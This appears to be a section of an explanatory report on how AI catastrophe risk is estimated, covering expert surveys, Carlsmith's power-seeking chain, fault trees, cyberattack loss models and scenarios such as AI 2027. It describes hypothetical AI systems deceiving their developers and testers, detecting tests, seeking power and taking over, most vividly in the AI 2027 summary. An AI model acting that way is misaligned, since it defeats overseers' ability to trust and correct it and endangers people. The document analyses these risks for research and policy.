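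The weight given to misaligned AI varies between sources. In 2020 it was given half the weight, assuming a catastrophe happens, but in the Delphi study it was rated somewhat less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks. The summit participants were divided over whether it needed more resources. These results could be compatible, since a risk can account for a large share of the worst outcomes without being the most likely cause of a smaller catastrophe.

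How highly experts rank manipulation depends on the question. Disinformation and influence came third among the Delphi experts' top concerns, and misinformation also worried many of AI Impacts' respondents. But the Delphi experts thought false information was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than weapons and cyberattacks. None of the surveys gives a separate weight to manipulating a few officials or engineers, although that may be the most direct way for manipulation to cause sudden mass harm.

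The recurring rankings deserve some weight, but they are not independent. Many respondents read the same research and followed the same news, so they could share the same mistakes.

| Survey | Who answered | What the numbers measure | Harm and period | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Median share of an assumed catastrophe | Existential catastrophe, no deadline | 10–12.5% for each of five scenarios; 20% for "other" |
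| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, late 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Share of respondents with substantial or extreme concern | 11 scenarios, next 30 years | More than half for six scenarios; at least a third for all 11 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Median probability, all pathways together | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power, no deadline | 10% |
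| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | 272 AI risk experts | Average probability, business as usual | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities 21.5%; weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%; power centralization 18.0%; competitive dynamics 16.6% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit participants | Average priority, from −2 to +2 | No threshold or period | Human takeover +0.78; misaligned takeover −0.14 |
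| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | LEAP's AI experts | Median probability, all pathways together | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Slow progress: 0.08% by 2030, 2% by 2100; rapid progress: 1% and 10% |

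## How do risk models turn steps and pathways into one estimate?

In a risk model, an analyst divides a pathway into steps, estimates each step, and combines the estimates into one probability by a fixed rule. Survey respondents, by contrast, can arrive at a probability by any method, including a hunch. Because a risk model's method is explicit, two people who disagree about the result can look for the step where they differ. But the rule can produce a bad answer even if every estimate is reasonable.

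### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to active loss of control. It sets out six premises that would all have to come true by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at skills that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them | 65% | 65% |
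| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their developers' intentions than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
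| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40%, the third and fifth, reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the systems actively deceived their testers. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but still very far from the defeat of humanity.

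Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes would have been enough, since the total doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%). When he tried his own low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

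Readers can also replace individual numbers. Someone who thinks the AI systems of 2026 have removed all doubt about the first premise can set its probability to 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. They need to reconsider the other five premises only if the same evidence affects those too.

### Why long chains can give low answers

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one common mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the final estimate. An analyst who never goes above 80% for any step will get at most 11% from a chain of ten steps and about 1% from a chain of twenty, whatever the subject.

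It's also hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a misaligned AI system has to get past four safety checks. Each check misses it 80% of the time at a careless company and 20% of the time at a careful one. If both kinds of company are equally likely, the average miss rate is 50%, and an analyst who multiplies that rate across all four checks gets a 6% chance that the system gets past them all.

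The correct answer is 21%. If the first check misses the system, the company is probably careless, so the second check is more likely to miss it too. The probabilities that each check misses the system, given that any earlier checks missed it, are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. The analyst's answer is less than a third of the correct one, although 50% is the right figure for each check taken alone.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledged that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. If his six numbers are right, his total is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He thought the missing routes might add a percentage point or two. He also deliberately excluded cases where people use AI to take power themselves.

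In reply to the general objection, Carlsmith said that a short argument can have the opposite fault. When asked a single question about catastrophe, people may overlook how many things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do need a long series of events. He also rewrote his argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The matching result is weak support, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

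The objection is a good reason to suspect that a long chain gives too low an estimate, but it doesn't show how much too low. It applies less to an analyst who carefully conditions each step on the earlier ones, as Carlsmith tried to do.

### Fault trees

Engineers represent alternative routes with a fault tree, which works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 US study of nuclear reactors was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

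In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. An AND gate near the top has six conditions. Superintelligence must be possible by this route, someone must build the "seed" AI that starts the process, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must also fail, the AI must not adopt safe goals on its own, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

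The conditions form a chain like Carlsmith's, but they have branches below them. For example, developers could create the seed AI with a new design or by copying a human brain. Copying a brain means scanning it, turning the scan into a digital description, and running that description as a simulation.

With invented numbers, if those three steps have conditional probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40%, their AND gate gives 10%. If a new design has a 30% chance of success, and the two routes are independent, the OR gate gives

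*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A) × *P*(B) = 10% + 30% − 3% = 37%

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both routes succeed. Sotala argues that AI risk is disjunctive, which amounts to saying that critics have treated an OR gate as a long AND gate.

Sometimes nobody knows which gate is correct. Developers might make an AI's goals safe through measures taken before it starts to improve itself or while it is improving. Barrett and Baum were unsure whether either set of measures would be enough or both would be necessary, so they marked this part of the tree "AND/OR?". Suppose the early measures have a 50% chance of failing and the later ones a 40% chance, independently. If either set is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which has a 20% chance. If both sets are necessary, the chance of unsafe goals is 70%, and more precise figures for the two failures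 would not remove the difference between these results.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the inputs too uncertain, but their tree still shows where a safeguard would act. For example, they suggest that boards reviewing risky research might be better at stopping a large dedicated project than at stopping an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

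Fault trees work best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. That is realistic for a reactor but much less so for an AI system that can attempt almost any task on a computer. A branch nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, so Jackson and colleagues regard many current models as giving lower bounds on risk.

### Hazards, events and consequences

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses a simpler structure made up of a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event (a change in circumstances) and a consequence (the result). For biological, chemical and similar weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

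The paper applies this to six catastrophic risks and adds flowcharts with more detailed steps. It gives no probabilities because its purpose is to find where someone could interrupt the process. In the weapons case, a developer could reduce the hazard by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, a DNA supplier could prevent the event by refusing an order, and vaccines could limit the consequence.

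The paper also separates linear pathways from those with feedback or cascading failures. It classifies misuse of AI to make weapons as linear, so a chain of steps describes it fairly well. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into a chain. Changes in the economy affect the state, which then affects the economy again, so there is no natural first or last step to multiply. Growth models of self-improvement avoid this problem by putting the feedback into an equation, but nobody has a comparable equation for how institutions stop serving people.

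### From benchmark scores to attack losses

The probabilities in Carlsmith's chain were his own judgement. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, have tried to tie such numbers to tests of what AI can do. They began with the step of a cyberattack in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company creates and installs malware.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity experts that the criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then showed them five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated how often the group would succeed with an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder.

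The experts put the success rate at 30 to 35% with the AI models available at the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts still disagreed widely.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes a later, larger project that built nine models of whole attacks, from simple phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four factors to estimate yearly losses.

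| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $22 million |

The table's figures are invented, but they show why the researchers estimated all four factors. The loss more than doubles even though no factor rises by more than 40%.

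To estimate each attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They then estimated the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. Scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws, determined which estimate to use. A computer then drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the overall estimate.

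With AI at its October 2025 level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The fall may be partly an artefact, because the estimates with AI often had a narrower range than the original ones, and excluding the most expensive cases lowers the average.

### Where judgement still enters

Benchmark scores don't measure how many criminals will decide to attack, or how often a step will succeed in a real company, so people have to estimate both. For the ransomware model alone, each expert had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making up to 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One of them gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they had overlooked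 the latter.

Human experts estimated only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. When the AI also estimated the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total losses than the AI's did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

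The benchmarks also match the steps imperfectly. Neither tests how well AI can deceive an employee, so the models use scores on technical problems instead. AISI's later results on simulated networks suggest that the level of AI ability treated as current in October 2025 is already out of date.

Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are most useful for comparing the steps of one attack, since a defender can learn which step matters most even if the dollar total is wrong. They measure yearly financial damage, not the chance of a catastrophe, so their results can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

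Some researchers use less precise estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the nine attack models, mentions an approach that places each risk in a band spanning orders of magnitude. The evidence may not support a more precise estimate.

More detailed models also have more dependencies between inputs to get right. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten inputs has 45. Most models assume that the inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The nine attack models partly account for this by linking several steps to the same benchmark, so their chances of success rise together.

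### Combining several pathways

Once each pathway has a probability, the analyst can try to estimate the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk over some period is 4% from an AI takeover, 3% from an engineered pandemic and 3% from a cyberattack. The total depends on how the three events are related.

| Relationship | Chance of at least one |
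|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same period | 10% |
| Independent | 9.7% |
| Both smaller risks always happen as part of a takeover | 4% |

The independent figure is 100% minus the chance of avoiding all three events, which is 96% × 97% × 97%, or 90.3%. In the last row, the AI takes over by releasing a pathogen or attacking computer networks, and neither catastrophe happens in any other way. Adding the three risks would then count some disasters two or three times.

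A shared cause changes the combined risk less than one might expect. Suppose governments are equally likely to regulate AI well, which removes all three risks, or badly, which doubles them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.4%, barely below the figure for independent risks. If all the risk instead comes from a worst case that has a one-in-ten chance of occurring and makes each catastrophe ten times as likely, the total is still 7.1%. For risks this small, an analyst should worry more about whether two pathways describe the same event than about such correlations.

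The possible range for the total risk widens as analysts list more pathways, so readers can infer very little about the total from the MIT Delphi study's separate estimates for 18 risks.

### Which pathway gets the blame?

Overlap also makes it difficult to divide the total among pathways. Suppose rapid self-improvement has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the risk of catastrophic manipulation is 10%, because the resulting AI is far better at deceiving people. Otherwise the risk is 1%. The total risk from manipulation is

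20% × 10% + 80% × 1% = 2.0% + 0.8% = 2.8%

The 2.0 points could fairly be attributed to either pathway, since self-improvement produced the dangerous ability and manipulation turned it into harm. The example can also include an unrelated 1.2% risk from a cyberattack that never coincides with the other catastrophe.

| | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
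| Cyberattack | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Total | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Manipulation is involved in 70% of the total risk, cyberattacks in 30% and self-improvement in 50%. These shares are all correct, but they add up to 150% because manipulation and cyberattacks are ways the harm happens, while self-improvement is how the ability arose. An analyst can make the shares add up to 100% by using only the rows of the table or only its columns.

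The risk a pathway is involved in can be slightly larger than the risk it causes. If rapid self-improvement were prevented, the 20% of cases in which it would have happened would still carry the ordinary 1% risk, so the total would fall by 1.8 percentage points rather than 2.0.

Analysts who need a single list of shares can use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among the factors that jointly produce it. They add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the risk. For the 2.8% risk from manipulation, the factors are self-improvement and the ability to manipulate. Self-improvement adds nothing if the AI can't manipulate anyone and 1.8 points if it can, so it averages 0.9. The ability to manipulate adds 1.0 point without self-improvement and 2.8 with it, so it averages 1.9. The two averages add up to 2.8, so self-improvement's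 share is 32% and manipulation's is 68%.

Murray and colleagues used this method to divide the effect of AI among the four factors in their attack models. No factor was consistently the most important. The shares add up because the method splits the joint effect evenly between the factors, which is a convention rather than an empirical finding. In this example, self-improvement plays a part in 71% of manipulation catastrophes, even though its share is 32%.

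The benefits of safeguards can also overlap. A perfect safeguard against self-improvement would remove 1.8 points, and a perfect safeguard against manipulation would remove 2.8. Both together would still remove only 2.8, so adding the first to the second would bring no further reduction.

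## What do scenarios add to probabilities?

Scenario analysis is a way to work out how events could unfold, including who might build a dangerous AI system and who might have a chance to stop it. A single probability, such as Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk, leaves out these details. Planners describe a few detailed, internally consistent futures, often without giving them probabilities. American military planners developed the method in the 1950s. It became famous in the 1970s because planners at the oil company Shell had thought through a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973.

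Scenario planners usually begin with a decision, such as whether a government should rely on safeguards inside AI companies. They list the uncertainties that could change the answer and keep the few that matter most. They combine the possible outcomes into a handful of futures, discard combinations that make no sense, and trace how each remaining future could develop from the present. Finally, they look for early signs of which future is coming. Forecasters instead estimate the probability that a specific event will happen by a deadline. LEAP used parts of both approaches when it described slow and rapid AI progress and asked for forecasts under each.

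### Five futures without probabilities

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* grew out of a 2023 exercise with over 70 experts. The office picked five uncertainties and defined two plausible extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against the others cut the list to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the office rewrote the set with six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, effects on jobs and global cooperation.

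| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Misuse and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences generally keep pace with attackers |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Attackers generally outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Shared safety standards limit severe misuse |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are mostly safe but displace many workers |
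| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals hold significant control over critical systems |

Scenarios can reveal a weakness in a policy that a probability of catastrophe would not. AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but the office scored security at 4 out of 5 in Slow Burn and 2 out of 5 in Open Frontier. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best models, and criminals could download one and remove its safeguards. A minister who tested a law requiring AI companies to build in safeguards would therefore find that it achieved little in that scenario.

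The office said the likelihood of each scenario was outside the scope of its work. The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so including one Take-Off scenario doesn't mean that Take-Off has a 20% chance. The scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, and they leave out any response by the UK government.

The office still judges likelihood in its findings, writing that AI systems "will likely" become more autonomous and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. Leaving out numbers is reasonable for checking whether a policy would work in several futures, but it is less helpful to a department that has to decide how much of its budget to spend on preparing for Take-Off.

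### How the pathways connect in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a single future almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and was known for a 2021 scenario that anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That success is modest evidence of skill, since he also got many things wrong and few people remember the scenarios that failed.

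AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. The scenario assumes that money and chips remain available, that automated programming leads to automated research, and that no shortage stops AI from continuing to speed up AI research. It also assumes that training gives the most advanced systems goals that nobody intended.

In the scenario, self-improvement comes first. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and within months AI is doing most of the research. Chinese spies have stolen an earlier model, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is about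 two months behind.

In one ending, the committee patches the visible problem and carries on. Agent-4's successor wins officials' trust with excellent advice, gains a role in the army and the economy, and in 2030 kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee takes Agent-4 offline and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. These systems obey a very small group. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

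Nearly all the main pathways appear here as stages of one story. Self-improvement produces the system, and theft creates pressure to hurry. The system has misaligned aims, gains access by persuading people, and uses a weapon to kill.

### Where the dates come from

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were later. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every later year less, and still have a median after 2028.

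For the first milestone, the authors extrapolated METR's time horizons to the point where an AI could do the work of the best programmers. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. If a step would take people four years and AI made research eight times as fast, it would take six months.

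By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo founded, preferred a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI doubled their speed, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20 times. The gain would then have to grow from 1 (twice normal speed) to 19 (20 times normal speed), which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

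The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR suspected this was too low. Anthropic's staff reported about four times. With everything else unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives 33 months and starting from four gives 13. The project's other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave dates similar to Kokotajlo's central estimate. This is weak confirmation because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

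### What the authors' grading can and cannot test

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions with what happened and estimates that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

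The grade depends on the averaging method. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power. The authors considered computing power less informative than direct measures of ability, so they averaged by category instead.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to project new dates. Part of the rise may come from a change in the grading, since the team had dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. The team also recorded a clear miss, since China's government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 as it does in the scenario.

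Three months later, the assessment had reversed. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (1.3 to three times was plausible), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if this was right, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of this change but put the chance somewhat below 50%. In a separate post, Zvi noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to what happens next.

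In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. The whole scenario depends on this measure, but the overall grade averaged it with revenue and computing power. The 75% pace therefore didn't reliably show whether the feedback loop had started.

Grades of this kind can't test the later steps. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody can grade a claim about a model's alignment until something goes badly wrong. People can also agree on benchmark scores but disagree about the future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Lifland, whose dates differ from other forecasters' because of how much he thinks benchmarks reveal. Accurate predictions about revenue and coding in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would deceive a committee in 2027.

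### A future in which AI is normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a very different future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades and under human control.

Their argument rests on the delay between inventing something and using it. Narayanan separates new methods, the products people build with them, early use, and the slow adaptation of whole organisations, each with its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Hospitals and banks have further reasons for caution, since their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee them.

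Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to limit what an AI system may do, monitor it and keep ways to switch it off, as they do with other risky technology, so safety wouldn't rely on the system having the right goals. They also argue that nobody would put an AI in charge of something critical before it had proved itself in less important work. In *AI 2027*, however, the misaligned system gains its power by doing excellent work until people trust it. Trying a system out on less important work first offers little protection if the system can tell it is being tested.

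| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Who must adopt AI before it becomes dangerous? | AI companies, then the government and army | Many organisations, each at its own speed |
| What slows AI research? | Mainly computing power, which better software stretches further | Real-world testing and feedback, which more AI cannot easily speed up |
| Does intelligence bring power? | Yes, through planning, persuasion and new technology | Only as far as people and institutions allow |
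| What keeps AI under control? | Goals that training gets right | Limited permissions, monitoring, law and competition |

The deepest disagreement is in the top row. OpenBrain doesn't need hospitals or banks to adopt its systems, because their most important use is in its own research. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not slow the feedback. It would still delay the later stages, because an AI could gain control of an army only after the army had bought it.

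*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that effects may arrive gradually at first and then speed up. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show that they will speed up.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. METR's estimate concerned a different company and a different quantity. The two findings are compatible if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks that people still connect. Progress would then be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but people would have a larger role than in *AI 2027*.

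They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did counts against this, although each participant had only £1 to give.

A government has to act before the argument over AI is settled. According to course material from Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it is not.

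### Why detail makes a story too convincing

A vivid scenario can mislead even when every part of it is plausible. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

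Specialists make this mistake too. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave a similar problem to 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% without the invasion and 0.47% with it. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, so it seemed more likely, even though adding a condition can't make an event more likely.

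*AI 2027* supplies such reasons at every step. The theft explains the hurry, and the hurry explains why the committee keeps using a system it distrusts. A reader can finish the story with a higher estimate of the probability of AI takeover without having learned anything about how often companies behave like this. Readers who never multiply the probabilities of the steps tend to overestimate the probability of the outcome, whereas Yudkowsky's Multiple Stage Fallacy leads to underestimates.

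People are less likely to judge a detailed case more probable than a general one when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about men in a health survey, and 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 futures in the same way. To use invented numbers, perhaps 40 contain automated AI research by 2030. In 15 of those 40, a misaligned system gains real influence, and in five of those 15, it takes over. In perhaps one of the five, the takeover ends with biological weapons. Counting this way makes it obvious that the exact ending is much rarer than the general danger.

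### What detail is good for

Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be right than detailed ones, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is improbable.

Scenario writers have to fill in steps that a survey question leaves out. An expert can give human extinction from AI a 10% chance without deciding how software in a data centre would obtain weapons, or why its owners would not notice. *AI 2027* had to answer both questions, so critics can dispute its answers.

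Detailed scenarios also show how solving one problem can create another. In the more hopeful ending, the committee solves misalignment but is left with an obedient superintelligence that no court or voter controls. Better alignment could therefore move part of the risk from misalignment to human takeover, which an analyst who weights the two pathways separately might miss.

A third use of scenarios is to find the moments when someone could still choose differently. In AI 2027, the committee's choice depends heavily on OpenBrain's lead, since a company nine months ahead can pause for a long time without losing its lead, while a company one month ahead may feel that it can't. AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in early 2026 its authors judged the real gap to be at most two months. The smaller gap makes it harder for one company to pause voluntarily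 than in the scenario, and makes agreements between companies more important.

The same team wrote its next scenario around that kind of agreement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so its date should not count as evidence that superintelligence will arrive later.

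Decision points can also give forecasters better questions. Besides asking for the chance of a catastrophe, a survey could ask how likely a company with a rival two months behind is to keep using its best model after finding that the model deceives its overseers. OpenAI faced a much milder version of that choice in July 2026, when it let testing resume shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

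## Why do the estimates differ so much, and how far can they be trusted?

Experts in LEAP and the MIT Delphi study estimated the risk of AI disasters in the next few years, and their answers seem to contradict each other. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031. Together, these figures imply a roughly 15% chance by 2031 (62% × 25%). The Delphi experts gave an average chance of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030.

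| | LEAP | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Result | About 15% by 2031 | 21.5% by 2030 |
| Causes | Any AI-driven event | Dangerous capabilities only |
| Deaths needed | 50 | More than a million |
| Financial threshold | $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Other harm | Does not count | Counts, for example a global collapse of democracy |
| New safeguards | Whatever the forecaster expects | None |
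| Type of average | Median | Mean |

LEAP's figure should be higher than the Delphi figure because it covers every cause, a slightly longer period and much smaller disasters. Any single event that met the Delphi threshold for deaths or financial losses would also meet LEAP's.

### Where the gap might come from

Part of the gap could come from how the two studies treat intangible harm. An expert who expected AI to bring total surveillance but no deaths could give a high estimate in the Delphi study and a low one in LEAP.

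Delphi experts may also have added up many small losses, whereas LEAP asked about one event. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a Delphi expert who thought the question "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened. The expert gave the example of 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000 a year, who lose a year's work to AI, for a total loss of $10 million. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe.

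Cybercrime losses would add up even faster. LEAP's median expert expected that, if AI progress was slow, the losses victims report to the FBI would be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. The total from 2026 to 2030 would be roughly $170 billion, although AI would cause only part of it and no single crime would come close to $100 billion.

The Delphi result is a mean, so a few experts who counted this way could have raised it a lot, whereas they would hardly have changed a median. If one expert in ten answered 100%, the other nine would need to average only 13% for the mean to be 21.5%.

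The Delphi figure of 21.5% is also for a case with no new safeguards, and it falls to 12% with practical ones. LEAP's forecasters could allow for whatever safeguards they expected, so their figure is best compared with a value between those two.

The Delphi scale also had a gap. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. But the level below still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round up or down.

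These differences could account for the whole gap, but the published averages combine all types of harm, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes. Even 12% is surprisingly close to LEAP's 15% if the Delphi experts were mainly thinking of disasters with a million deaths. The 21.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people, and quoting it that way probably overstates what the experts believed.

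### Wording and answer options

Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures from 10% to 99.99%. Some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

People can also disagree about what a probability is supposed to express. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with one side showing a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides. Someone who judges by the visible sides would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. Someone who counts only known stars would say one in six, and someone who counts every side that might have a star would say four in six. An expert asked how likely an AI catastrophe is may be reasoning in any of these three ways.

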